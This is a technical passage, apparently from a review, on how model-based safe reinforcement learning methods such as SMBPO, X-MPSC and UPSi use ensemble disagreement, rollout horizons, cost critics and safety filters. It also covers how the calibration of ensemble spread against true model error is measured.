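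Many Gaussian process methods treat successive errors as independent. *The Past Does Matter* (Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart, 2022) calls this assumption incorrect. Avoiding it requires conditioning the process on each simulated trajectory's earlier values, and the computation grows with the cube of the horizon. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) adds that sampling whole trajectories suffers from the curse of dimensionality over long horizons. Avoiding the assumption with an ensemble takes almost no extra computation, since the algorithm only has to store which member it picked.

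Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025), in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, criticise redrawing for what looks like the opposite reason, that it makes rollouts too random. Both criticisms are right. Add environmental noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each step of the drift example:

| Source of trajectories | Variance after $T$ steps | Standard deviation after 25 steps, if $\sigma = b$ |
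| --- | --- | --- |
| Environment | $T\sigma^2$ | $5b$ |
| Redrawn members | $T\sigma^2 + Tb^2$ | $7.1b$ |
| Kept members, pooled | $T\sigma^2 + T^2b^2$ | $25.5b$ |

Redrawn rollouts vary more than the environment does, but their spread is far smaller than the agent's uncertainty about where it will end up. Realistic training data should match the first row, while a safety margin for model error should be based on the last row.

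In the PETS experiments, the choice of model mattered more than the propagation method, although moment matching was unreliable on half-cheetah. Those experiments measured reward, so they provide little evidence about rare costs.

Safe methods differ in whether they keep the same model throughout a simulated trajectory. The robust cross-entropy planner, LAMBDA and CERL simulate each model separately from start to finish. ActSafe's Gaussian process experiments and most of SBSRL's experiments draw new values at every step, which made little difference in SBSRL's tests. SOOPER follows the mean model, but its penalties still account fully for persistent error because they grow in proportion to the number of steps, as the error does when one ensemble member is kept throughout.

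### Compounding error

Each prediction becomes the input for the next one, so errors build on earlier errors. If every step adds an error $\epsilon$ and the dynamics multiply existing errors by $L$, the error after $H$ steps is

$$\epsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}.$$

For $\epsilon$ = 1 centimetre and $L = 1.1$, this is 6 centimetres after 5 steps, 16 after 10 and 98 after 25. In practice the error can grow faster, because $\epsilon$ increases as the simulated states drift away from the training data. The algorithm also measures spread at the simulated states, which may no longer match the states the robot would visit.

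MBPO's short rollouts are one defence. Another is to stop a rollout when the ensemble members disagree. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this once any two members' predictions differ by more than a threshold. Without this rule, its planner did worse than the plain MBPO policy on a simulated reaching task.

Frauenknecht and colleagues propose Infoprop instead of redrawing, and it also removes the disagreement from the simulated states. In the wall example from the first section, the noise variance was 0.04 and the epistemic variance 0.02, so a redrawn prediction has a variance of 0.06. Infoprop keeps two thirds (0.04/0.06) of that prediction's deviation from the average and adds fresh noise with variance 0.013. This brings the variance to $\tfrac{4}{9} \times 0.06 + 0.013 = 0.04$, the noise variance alone. The fresh noise represents the uncertainty about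 the real outcome that comes from model error. Infoprop adds up the entropy (a measure of randomness) of this noise across steps and stops the rollout when either a single step's entropy or the total exceeds a threshold.

This works well for learning. Frauenknecht and colleagues report that a small one-wheeled robot trained this way outperformed a nonlinear predictive controller after 11 minutes of real-world data. For a constraint, however, only the stopping rule protects against model error, because the rollouts contain none of the ensemble's disagreement. The method also assumes that the model's bias is negligible wherever a rollout continues, so it does not account for drift shared by all members.

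### SMBPO

Short rollouts are enough if danger always becomes visible within a few steps. A driver who can see further than the car's stopping distance can brake for any stationary obstacle. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) base the SMBPO algorithm on this idea in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*. They assume deterministic dynamics and a known set of unsafe states. They call a state irrecoverable if it is not itself unsafe but every sequence of actions from it leads to an unsafe state. Their main assumption is that every such sequence reaches an unsafe state within $H^*$ steps.

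In SMBPO's modified problem, an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and receives a reward of $-C$ at every later step. An unsafe action can then earn at most $r_{\max}$ for $H^*$ steps, followed by $-C$ forever. A safe action can be followed by at least $r_{\min}$ forever. Comparing the two discounted sums shows that an optimal policy avoids unsafe actions if

$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}.$$

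With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, $C$ must exceed 0.11 for $H^* = 10$ but 151 for $H^* = 500$.

For a learned model, the proof assumes uniform coverage, meaning that the set of possible next states always contains the true one. An action's worst-case value is its value under the worst next state in the set. If some action has a worst-case value of at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, the action with the highest worst-case value is safe.

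The practical version uses ten-step rollouts, picks a new ensemble member at each step, and trains its critic on the average outcome. Thomas and colleagues found that averaging worked better than using the worst case, which probably harmed exploration by being too conservative. But with averaging, the formula for $C$ is no longer sufficient. Suppose one of five members predicts an immediate crash and the other four predict a future worth 100, while all five value a detour at 70. With $C = 0.11$, the crash is worth −11, so the risky action averages $0.2 \times (-11) + 0.8 \times 100 = 77.8$ and the agent takes it. The worst-case rule would choose the detour, but with averaging the agent would choose it only if $C$ exceeded 0.5.

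Thomas and colleagues tested SMBPO on four simulated walking and running robots, with five random seeds. SMBPO earned rewards similar to or better than those of model-free safe methods with a fraction of the violations, and had fewer violations than MBPO. Larger fixed values of $C$ reduced violations but slowed learning. A violation in these tasks means the robot falls or its head touches the ground, which usually happens soon after it loses its balance. The results therefore don't show how SMBPO would handle dangers that develop more slowly, such as a battery running down far from a charger.

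### Zanger et al.: adaptive horizons and resampling

The best rollout length depends on how good the model is in each region. *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner, 2021) uses ensemble disagreement to set the rollout length. Its algorithm, CMBPO, limits expected total cost and measures disagreement by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between members' predictions, which is zero when the predicted distributions are identical.

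A rollout ends when the divergences along it add up to more than a threshold. Adaptive resampling mixes enough real transitions into the training data to keep the average divergence below a second threshold. If simulated data have twice the permitted divergence, half of the data must be real.

The designer sets the thresholds by training a first model on a small sample, picking a starting horizon and mixing ratio, and recording the resulting divergence. The thresholds therefore have no direct connection to the cost limit. The theory adds an error term to the predicted change in cost, but the algorithm drops this term from its cost constraint and limits disagreement separately. Its rollouts use the mean prediction of a randomly chosen ensemble member without the predicted noise, so the cost estimates also leave out randomness in the environment.

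The table shows the total cost, in thousands, that each method incurred before finding a safe policy with a set reward. The last three columns cover model-free methods.

| Task | CMBPO | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AntSafe | 18 | 527 | 422 | 385 |
| HalfCheetahSafe | 58 | 100 | 515 | 223 |
| AntCircle | 107 | 2395 | 1548 | 1576 |

These reductions are large, but CMBPO also needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. On the two Ant tasks, its total cost was 14 to 29 times lower, which is roughly what shorter training at a similar cost per step would produce. On HalfCheetahSafe, it was only 1.7 to 8.9 times lower. Zanger and colleagues note that CMBPO kept to the limit slightly less consistently than the safe baselines. They used four seeds for CMBPO and two for the other methods.

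The adaptive horizon clearly helped. With a fixed schedule in its place, the agent's value estimates often deteriorated, sometimes permanently. The benefit of adaptive resampling was less clear. CMBPO also did poorly in preliminary tests on Safety-Gym, which the paper attributes to partial observability and strong correlations between state dimensions.

### MBPPO-Lagrangian

Shortening a rollout also removes the costs from later steps. In *Model-based Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via a Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithm*, Jayant and Bhatnagar (2022) simulate $H$ steps of an episode of length $T$ and pick a new ensemble member at every step. They point out that comparing the truncated cost with the full cost limit $d$ makes unsafe policies look safe. Scaling the limit to $dH/T$ still led to violations, which they attribute to model error, so they use a limit of $\beta d$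 and tune $\beta$. On the PointGoal task, smaller values of $\beta$ reduced the cost, but very small ones also reduced the reward.

A single factor $\beta$ has to compensate for both truncation and model error, and using it assumes that early costs predict later ones. If a robot usually meets its first hazard after step $H$, its simulated cost can be close to zero, and no positive value of $\beta$ will reveal the later hazards.

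A stopping rule determines when to collect new real data. After each policy update, every ensemble member separately simulates the old and new policies over the full episode. Training on the current models continues while the share of members in which reward improved stays above a threshold. This check keeps members separate, as a constraint on persistent error would require, but it measures only reward, so an update that raises the cost in every member can pass.

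Jayant and Bhatnagar tested their method on two Safety-Gym tasks, PointGoal and CarGoal, with 15 hazards instead of 10 and eight random seeds. Within 450,000 interactions, it found policies that met the limit and matched the final reward of model-free PPO-Lagrangian, which needed about 2 million. It had about 60% fewer violations in total because it finished learning sooner. Given the three- to fourfold gain in sample efficiency that they report, it violated the constraint 1.2 to 1.6 times as often per interaction as PPO-Lagrangian.

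### When a critic replaces the rest of the trajectory

Many methods cover the missing steps with a cost critic, a network $\hat V_c$ that estimates the cost still to come:

$$\hat J_c = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t c_t + \gamma^H \hat V_c(s_H).$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and costs spread evenly over a long episode, the critic supplies 90% of the estimate for a ten-step rollout and 86% for LAMBDA's 15 steps. Its share falls to 37% for 100 steps and 0.7% for 500.

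The dynamics spread does not include the critic's error. Suppose all five members correctly predict that a robot will incur a cost of 2 and reach a doorway after ten steps. The critic estimates the remaining cost from there at 3, but it is really 9. Every member gives a total of $2 + 0.90 \times 3 = 4.7$, so the spread is zero, but the true value is 10.1. With a limit of 10, even the worst-member rule accepts the policy.

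Such errors can arise because the data contain few costly episodes, or because of bootstrapping, in which a critic learns partly from its own estimates for later states. Policy optimisation then favours states where the critic's errors make the policy look better than it is. Ni and colleagues saw this problem with reward. Their agents succeeded with rollouts of 64 to 512 steps that stopped where disagreement was high, but variants with short rollouts failed because they severely overestimated future reward. The same problem in a cost critic would be underestimated future cost. Zanger and colleagues likewise note that short rollouts limit model error but make learning more vulnerable to unstable value estimates.

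SBSRL's cost critic takes the ensemble member's index as an input, so disagreement between members about events beyond the rollout can still affect the constraint. However, a single network produces the estimates for all members, so they may share its errors.

In *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2022) train a critic to predict the worst discounted constraint violation still to come as a Gaussian instead of a single number. They require a high quantile of this Gaussian to stay below zero, and during training a backup policy takes over when the quantile is positive. The method had far fewer training violations than its baselines at similar reward. But the Gaussian's variance comes from differences between simulated trajectories, so it does not reflect errors that all those trajectories share.

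### Uncertainty inside value estimates

In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) studied what goes wrong when value networks estimate their own epistemic uncertainty. Their experiments test exploration without a safety constraint, but a cost critic usually learns by the same kind of bootstrapping and could fail in the same ways.

Uncertainty estimates can collapse where there are no data. On a synthetic regression task, an ensemble of ten networks and a network with a randomised prior both gave low uncertainty in the gaps between clusters of training points. With a smoother random prior built from cosine waves, uncertainty grew with distance from the data.

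Bootstrapping causes a further problem for randomised priors. If the value estimate is $f + g$, where $f$ is trainable and $g$ is the frozen random prior, then training $f$ is equivalent to ordinary value learning with the altered reward

$$\tilde r = r + \gamma g(s',a') - g(s,a).$$

If $g$ is 0.5 at the current state and action and −0.3 at the next, a cost critic would treat a step with no cost as if it cost −0.8. A perfectly fitted $f$ would cancel this term, but in practice the term adds noise, which bootstrapping passes on to other states. Diaz-Bone and colleagues therefore split the estimate into three networks. One learns the mean value from rewards alone, another learns to cancel $g$ at visited states, and the third carries forward whatever remains. With a fixed cart-pole policy, the resulting uncertainty estimates identified unfamiliar states better and tracked the value error more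 closely than those from ordinary training.

The remainders at different steps can have opposite signs and cancel, much as redrawn drifts do. Carrying forward their absolute values instead led to substantially better exploration. The result is a running total of disagreement rather than a distribution over possible values. This total would need a weight if used in a cost constraint, as SOOPER's penalty does.

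The networks can also stop adapting. As the agent collects data, its uncertainty changes and so do the training targets. In a maze, a growing share of neurons became inactive and exploration stalled unless Diaz-Bone and colleagues periodically moved the weights partway towards a new random initialisation. A cost critic that stopped adapting could keep outputting an old margin after the policy had moved somewhere more dangerous.

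Diaz-Bone and colleagues do not prove that their uncertainty estimates are calibrated. Their prior also assumes that nearby states have similar values, which fails for two positions on opposite sides of a thin wall.

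## Safety filters that keep the agent where the members agree

Penalties and worst-case rules turn disagreement between ensemble members into a cost. A safety filter can instead simply keep the agent away from states and actions where the members disagree too much. Filters usually limit the state at every step, for example by requiring a minimum distance from a wall, rather than limiting expected total cost.

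### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter checks each action before the robot takes it. The policy proposes an action $a_t$, and a planner looks for a sequence $u_0, \dots, u_{N-1}$ that solves

$$\min \|a_t - u_0\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_n \in \mathbb{S}, \quad u_n \in \mathbb{A}, \quad s_N \in \mathbb{T}.$$

The sets $\mathbb{S}$ and $\mathbb{A}$ contain the allowed states and actions. From any state in the terminal set $\mathbb{T}$, a known controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely. If the proposed action has a safe continuation, the filter leaves it unchanged. The robot replans after every step and follows the rest of its last plan if the planner finds no solution, as in the Gaussian process method of Koller and colleagues.

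Suppose a robot drives at 2 m/s towards a wall 5 metres away and must stay at least 0.5 metres from it, which leaves 4.5 metres to stop. Each step lasts one second, and the robot can change its speed by at most 1 m/s per step. The policy proposes speeding up to 3 m/s. Even with full braking afterwards, the robot would travel 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 metres. The filter therefore allows only 2.5 m/s, from which the robot can stop in four steps after 2.5 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 4.5 metres. With a three-step horizon, the filter would allow only 2 m/s, because the robot could not stop within three steps from a higher speed.

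### Ensemble model predictive safety certification

A safety filter depends on its model of the dynamics. *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) uses five small Gaussian networks in place of a model derived from physics. In its method, X-MPSC, each ensemble member predicts a tube, a series of ellipsoids around its mean trajectory. At every step the planner passes the ellipsoid through the linearised dynamics and enlarges it by the member's predicted noise. A single action sequence must keep all five tubes within the constraints and bring them into the terminal set, which applies the worst-member rule to states instead of costs.

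1. A safe but poor controller collects 8,000 transitions, less than three minutes of experience at 50 steps per second. The ensemble and the first policy train on these data.
2. The filter checks every action of the policy. After $N$ failures in a row to find a plan, it replaces the constraints with heavy penalties.
3. After each epoch, the algorithm retrains the networks. The new terminal set is the convex hull of the states from which the planner had found a solution, delayed by several epochs to limit model exploitation.

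The safety argument assumes that the true state always lies in at least one member's ellipsoid. Gronauer and colleagues add that a state between the tubes is also acceptable, which follows because the allowed states form a convex set. The true state therefore only has to lie within or between the members' tubes, whereas SBSRL's proof requires one model that is close to the true dynamics everywhere.

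The terminal set is harder to justify. The argument requires it to lie inside the true safe set, but the paper describes the convex hull as an outer approximation. The original controller may not be able to keep the robot safe in the states the hull adds. The ellipsoids also look too small. The paper defines the margin for one step as a single predicted standard deviation. If a one-step plan leaves only that margin before the limit, Gaussian noise exceeds the margin 16% of the time.

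On four simulated tasks with five seeds each, X-MPSC had far fewer violations than five model-free methods, with slightly less reward than the best of them. Adding a rough physical model, with parameters 20% off, to each network's prediction cut violations about tenfold, and to zero on the pendulum, so model error probably caused most of the violations X-MPSC had without it. Across 54 configurations on the pendulum, violations fell as the ensemble grew from one to three to five members and rose with longer horizons.

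The planner failed to find a solution in at most 2% of steps on three tasks, but in up to 39% on a two-joint arm. It was also slow. With five ensemble members, 20 units per layer and a five-step horizon, planning took about 0.9 seconds, while a robot running at 50 steps per second has only 0.02 seconds per step. With 100 units per layer, planning took 26 seconds, so the dynamics models had to stay very small.

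### UPSi's certainty score

X-MPSC lets the agent enter a region where the members disagree widely, as long as none of their tubes crosses a limit. In *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026) argue that this leaves the filter open to model exploitation. Their filter, UPSi, adds a constraint that keeps every planned state and action in a trusted region.

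The idea comes from two earlier papers by the same group, from 2024 and 2025, which used disagreement to decide how far to trust simulated rollouts. The 2025 paper, which introduced Infoprop, also supplies the method for separating the variance. For $E$ members with means $\mu_e$ and noise covariances $\Sigma_e$, UPSi computes

$$\bar\Sigma = \Big(\frac{1}{E}\sum_e \Sigma_e^{-1}\Big)^{-1}, \qquad \bar\mu = \bar\Sigma\,\frac{1}{E}\sum_e \Sigma_e^{-1}\mu_e, \qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{E}\sum_e (\mu_e-\bar\mu)(\mu_e-\bar\mu)^\top.$$

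The aleatoric part $\bar\Sigma$ is a harmonic mean of the members' noise estimates. The mean $\bar\mu$ gives more weight to members that predict less noise, and $\hat\Sigma$ is the epistemic part. The certainty score is the aleatoric share of the total variance, averaged over the $n$ state dimensions:

$$g(s,a) = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\bar\Sigma(\bar\Sigma+\hat\Sigma)^{-1}\big).$$

The score $g(s,a)$ is 1 if the members agree perfectly and approaches 0 as their disagreement grows relative to the noise. The trusted region contains all state-action pairs with $g(s,a) \ge \xi$. In the wall example from the first section, the aleatoric variance is 0.04 and the epistemic variance is 0.02, so the score is 0.67. A threshold of 0.9 would reject this input because it allows the members' predictions a standard deviation of at most one third of the noise's, or 6.7 centimetres, and theirs is 14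 centimetres.

Because the score is a ratio, a large noise estimate makes a prediction look more certain. In the experiment by Jiménez and colleagues, the networks all missed the same part of a curve, and their noise estimates included the error. The score there would be close to 1, even though the mean was wrong.

Averaging over dimensions can also hide disagreement in a single dimension. If the members agree perfectly on 11 of a drone's 12 state coordinates, the score is at least 11/12 ≈ 0.92, however much they disagree on its roll angle. That is above the threshold of 0.9 that Frauenknecht and colleagues used for their drone. A separate threshold for each constrained coordinate would prevent this.

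### The ellipsoidal tube and its theorem

UPSi plans with one tube instead of five. The centre follows $\bar\mu$. With a single state dimension and no feedback controller, the radius $r_n$ grows according to

$$r_{n+1} = |F|\,r_n + \sqrt{\epsilon}\,\bar\sigma + e_n, \qquad e_n = \tfrac{1}{2}\ell_{\nabla\mu} r_n^2 + \ell_L\sqrt{\epsilon}\,r_n.$$

The first term carries the old uncertainty through the linearised dynamics, with slope $F$. The second adds the noise, which must stay within $\sqrt\epsilon$ standard deviations. The third, $e_n$, covers the linearisation error, using one constant for how fast the slope of the dynamics can change and another for how fast the noise level can change. In several dimensions, ellipsoids that enclose the sums replace the radii.

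If the noise term is 1 centimetre, $F = 1.1$ and $e_n = 0$, the radius after 15 steps is 32 centimetres. A feedback controller that reduces $F$ to 0.9 by steering the robot back towards the planned path would reduce the radius to 8 centimetres.

The theorem states that the tube contains every state the real system can reach under the planned controls. Besides bounded noise and smooth dynamics with known constants, it assumes that, inside the trusted region,

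- the model does not understate the noise, and
- the model is unbiased, so that its mean prediction equals the true mean.

The ensemble's spread only determines which inputs count as trusted. The theorem treats the mean prediction at those inputs as exact, so the tube does not include the spread. Frauenknecht and colleagues say that suitable initialisation can enforce the first assumption and that the second typically holds if the networks are flexible enough. But noisy data cause shared errors that flexibility does not remove, as in the linear model with two weights.

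The filter must also keep the whole tube inside the trusted region. The paper's lemma for this step has a mistake: it only requires a ball of radius $\ell_G r$ around the centre to be trusted, where $r$ is the tube's radius and $\ell_G$ is the most the score can change per unit of distance. With $\ell_G = 0.1$ and $r = 1$, that ball reaches only a tenth of the way to the tube's edge. Requiring a score of at least $\xi + \ell_G r$ at the centre would repair the argument.

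### UPSi's two experiments

In the first experiment, Frauenknecht and colleagues trained five networks on 30,000 rollouts of a simulated cart-pole. They computed the tube for one starting state and one sequence of planned actions, then ran the cart-pole simulation 100,000 times. The tube contained the simulated states throughout. This result supports the tube construction when the model is very accurate and the noise bound and smoothness constants are known. The experiment did not test the certainty score, because they assumed that the model was inside its trusted region.

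The second experiment combined UPSi with MBPO on three tasks, with eight seeds each. The constants were unknown, so the filter used a simpler tube that adds variances instead of radii. The filter also had no feedback controller, applied the certainty constraint only to the centre of the tube, and softened the constraints with penalties. According to the paper, these changes "break the formal guarantees".

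| | Pendulum | Cartpole | Drone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State dimensions | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Certainty threshold $\xi$ | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Probability level of the tube | 70% | 95% | 40% |
| Training steps without a solution, UPSi | 0.04% | 0.75% | 0.42% |
| Training steps without a solution, X-MPSC | 0.56% | 7.15% | 0.65% |
| Planning time per action, UPSi | 0.04–0.10 s | 0.27–1.7 s | 10–26 s |

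UPSi earned about as much reward as plain MBPO and had fewer violations than X-MPSC, especially on Cartpole and Drone. The drone's level of 40% applies to all 12 coordinates jointly, so it still leaves a margin of 3.2 standard deviations on each, more than the 1.55 left by the pendulum's level of 70%.

It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the certainty constraint, because UPSi also replaced five tubes with one, scaled the noise differently and used another solver. Frauenknecht and colleagues chose UPSi's settings by grid search on these tasks but gave X-MPSC the settings from the 2024 paper. A run with $\xi = 0$, which treats every input as trustworthy, would have isolated the constraint's effect. The grid search would also be a problem on a real robot, where every bad setting could cause accidents.

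The fallback protects the robot only until the last plan runs out. If the planner is still failing then, the robot carries out the policy's action unfiltered. The designers chose this because the original safe controller may no longer work everywhere in the terminal set once that set has grown. But it leaves the robot without a filter after a long run of failures, when it may need one most.

### Learned filters and limits

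Planning for 10 seconds before each action is impractical for a flying drone. In Dyna-SAuR, Eisele and colleagues instead train a network to filter actions. For each state, the network outputs a boundary between allowed and forbidden actions, and the filter moves a forbidden action to the nearest allowed one. On a cart-pole with forces between −1 and 1, the boundary might allow only forces of at least 0.3, so the filter would change a proposed force of −0.5 to 0.3.

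The filter network learns entirely from rollouts in the dynamics model. It receives a reward of 1 for every step that is both safe and trusted. A step is trusted if the entropy that Infoprop attributes to model error is below a threshold. An unsafe or untrusted step ends the rollout with a reward of $-1/(1-\gamma)$, or −100 for $\gamma = 0.99$, so the network learns to avoid unfamiliar inputs just as it avoids crashes. As the model improves, the trusted set grows, and the next filter can allow more actions.

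The value $Q$ of this reward has a useful interpretation. Eisele and colleagues prove that the expected time until failure is at least

$$\log_\gamma \frac{1 - Q(1-\gamma)}{2}.$$

For $Q = 90$, that is 298 steps. The bound applies to the real robot only as far as the model and the learned value are accurate.

Over ten seeds, Dyna-SAuR had at most one failure per run on a cart-pole that had to reach a distant goal. On both the cart-pole and a walking robot with 17 state dimensions, it had at least 100 times fewer failures than its baselines, which included another learned filter. These counts exclude failures during initial data collection, which took 30,000 steps on the cart-pole and 4 million on the walker, although the baselines had equally long warm-ups. None of the ablations removed the penalty for leaving the trusted set, so the penalty's contribution is unknown.

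The reachability certificate of Yu and colleagues needs no trusted region. The critic makes a Gaussian prediction of the worst future violation, and during training a backup policy takes over when $\mu + k\sigma$, a quantile of that prediction, is positive. With $\mu = -0.3$ and $\sigma = 0.2$, the proposed action passes for $k = 1$ but not for $k = 2$. After training, the agent uses a milder rule. It looks along the line between the proposed action and the backup action for the passing action closest to the proposed one.

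Yu and colleagues achieved their low violation counts with $k = 2$ on a cart-pole and a quadrotor, and with $k = 1$ on two navigation tasks. With the backup policy switched off, raising $k$ from −1 to 3 on one navigation task steadily reduced the number of unsafe episodes and hardly changed the reward.

The simplest rule is a hard limit on disagreement among ensemble members inside an ordinary planner. Kim and colleagues (2023) used this approach for autonomous vehicles and wheeled robots, and their planner avoided uncertain states and actions. But this limit alone does not ensure that the vehicle will still have an acceptable action at the next step, which is why a predictive filter needs its terminal set.

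### Is sorting easier than measuring?

A penalty works only if some multiple of the ensemble's spread exceeds the model's error everywhere. A trusted region needs only a small error wherever the spread is below a threshold. Suppose three inputs have spreads of 1, 2 and 10 centimetres and errors of 1, 2 and 100 centimetres. A penalty has to multiply every spread by 10 to cover the third input, which makes the agent ten times too cautious at the other two. A threshold of 5 centimetres excludes the third input and keeps the other two.

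There is some direct evidence that ensembles can sort inputs this way. Eisele and colleagues took the models from the first five iterations of a cart-pole run and compared their predictions with the real dynamics on two grids of 6,561 states, with 32 actions in each state. Every trusted input had a one-step error below 0.01. The models were also accurate in a much larger region than the trusted one, so the rule was conservative. However, the test covered one run of one task, and each grid varied only two of the four state coordinates. Errors of 0.01 can still matter over a long simulation. If 42 of them shifted the pole's angle in the same direction, they would add up to the entire permitted range on that side.

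Sorting is less forgiving in another respect, because UPSi leaves no margin for model error on trusted inputs. In the pendulum experiment, the threshold of 0.9 allows the members' predictions to spread by one third of the noise's standard deviation. If the mean prediction is wrong by that much in the same direction at each of the ten planned steps, and the errors simply add, the chance of crossing a limit that the simplified tube just touches rises from 6% to 31%.

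Wrongly trusting a region is far more dangerous. In the earlier example, the robot approaches the wall at 2.5 m/s. If the floor ahead is wet, braking might reduce its speed by only 0.5 m/s per step. All five members were trained on dry floor and predict a reduction of 1 m/s. The score is high and the tube is narrow, so the plan passes. After the next step, the robot is 0.5 metres from the wall and still moving at 2 m/s, and no safe plan exists. The fallback is to keep braking, but the same wrong model produced that plan, and the robot hits the wall at 1.5 m/s.

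Data from the crash can correct the model. But if the robot happens to survive, the planner may already have added states on the wet floor to the terminal set, and later plans can end there. UPSi's theory assumes that the trusted region only grows from one episode to the next, and its terminal set keeps every state it has ever included.

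## Measuring and correcting the calibration of ensemble spread

Penalties, worst-member rules and filters all assume some relation between an ensemble's spread and the model's error. Researchers can measure that relation wherever they can observe the true next state, but the result depends on the metric and the test inputs.

### Coverage, scale and rank

Let $e_i$ be the error of the ensemble's mean prediction at input $i$, and $\sigma_i$ the standard deviation it predicts there. Interval coverage is the share of inputs with $|e_i| \le k\sigma_i$. If the errors are Gaussian and every $\sigma_i$ is right, coverage is 68% for $k=1$ and 95% for $k=2$. The root mean square of the standardised errors, or z-RMS, measures scale:

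$$z\text{-RMS} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \frac{e_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}}.$$

The measure of scale is 1 if the predicted deviations are the right size on average and larger if they are too small. Spearman's rank correlation compares the ranking of inputs by spread with their ranking by error. It is 1 if the rankings match and about 0 if they are unrelated.

These measures can disagree. The three inputs in the previous section had spreads of 1, 2 and 10 centimetres and errors of 1, 2 and 100 centimetres. The rank correlation between spread and error is 1, and coverage at one spread is 67%, close to the Gaussian target of 68%. But the z-RMS is 5.8, because the third error is ten times its spread.

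The penalty weight $\kappa$ can correct any constant error in the scale of the spread, so a penalty only needs the ratio of error to spread to vary little across inputs. A bound with a multiplier fixed in advance also needs the right scale, so coverage is the relevant measure. Rank correlation comes closest to measuring whether a threshold on spread will work, but it can be misleading. If spread ranks 1,000 inputs perfectly by error, except that the ten with the largest errors have the ten smallest spreads, the rank correlation is still 0.94. Any threshold that admits at least ten inputs would then admit the ten with the largest errors.

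Noise and ensemble size also affect the target values. In the wall example from the first section, the spread was 0.14 metres and the total standard deviation was 0.24 metres. Even if the model is right, only about 44% of observed distances fall within one spread of the mean, so noisy outcomes should be compared with the total standard deviation. Five exact posterior draws would give a z-RMS of about 1.55 rather than 1, because the standard deviation estimated from five draws is often too small.

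### Penalties against true model error

In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Lu, Ball and colleagues compared six penalties with the true one-step error of dynamics models for two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper. In the first test, they trained an ensemble on one recorded dataset and measured its error on datasets that other policies had collected.

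The second test is closer to the conditions in which a constraint has to work. Lu and colleagues trained policies inside the model without a penalty and picked the five whose predicted return most exceeded their true return. They then replayed every step of these policies' rollouts in the original simulator to find the true next state. The table gives rank correlations with squared error for four of the penalties.

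| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other datasets | HalfCheetah, exploited model | Hopper, other datasets | Hopper, exploited model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest difference between two members | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted noise, as in MOPO and CAP | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

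The ensemble standard deviation here includes the members' predicted noise. It ranked errors well, but on HalfCheetah its rank correlation with the error dropped by a quarter on the rollouts that exploit the model. The Pearson correlation, which is high only if the penalty is roughly proportional to the error, was even lower on those rollouts, at 0.52 for HalfCheetah and 0.55 for Hopper. These correlations are a weak basis for using a single weight $\kappa$. Adding members did not reliably help, and sometimes the rank correlation rose while the Pearson correlation fell.

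Lu and colleagues also tested how well the penalties detect the steps with the largest 1% of errors. The ensemble standard deviation was higher for a randomly chosen large-error step than for a randomly chosen other step 93% of the time. But averaged over thresholds, only about a quarter of the flagged steps had large errors. When a penalty is used as a filter, false alarms only reduce reward, while missed large errors are dangerous. Neither number gives the share of large errors missed at the chosen threshold.

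### Measurements on world models

Ensemble spread can correlate with prediction error and still be too large or too small. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) measured both the correlation and the scale for the Robotic World Model, a learned simulator of a four-legged robot. A follow-up to that model, RWM-U, uses the spread of five ensemble members as a penalty on reward. Over rollouts of up to 100 steps, the spread had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the error. At 100 steps, however, only 4.6% of errors were no larger than the spread, against a target of 68%.

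Part of the shortfall is present at the first step, where coverage was 16%. To reach 68% coverage, the ensemble spread would have to be multiplied by 6.6 at one step, 31 over 100 steps and 42 over 368 steps. A penalty weight could compensate for the factor of 6.6 but not for its growth with the horizon.

The growth can be traced to the released code, which feeds the average prediction back to all five members, so the spread at step 100 is still the spread of a single step. When Singh let each member follow its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps rose to 33%. The members also share most of their network. Singh trained other models and tested them on unseen episodes. Three fully separate networks reached 48% coverage with their own rollouts, compared with 42% for five members with a shared network.

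The predicted noise was even further off, at less than a thousandth of the one-step error. A simple coverage test would have detected this. The code trains the noise prediction on the squared error of a random sample from the predicted Gaussian. The expected value of this loss is $(\mu - y)^2 + \sigma^2$, which is smallest at $\sigma = 0$, so training drives the predicted noise towards zero whatever the data.

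The measurements cover one robot, one gait and ten 20-second episodes, and the released model may have trained on some of them. Singh did not train a policy, so it is unknown how much the wrong scale would matter in practice.

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, found a much weaker relationship. Their three-member ensemble predicts features of camera images while a simulated robot pushes a T-shaped block, and they translate the predictions back into positions to measure physical error. The rank correlation between ensemble spread and this error was 0.56 one step ahead and 0.22 by step 15.

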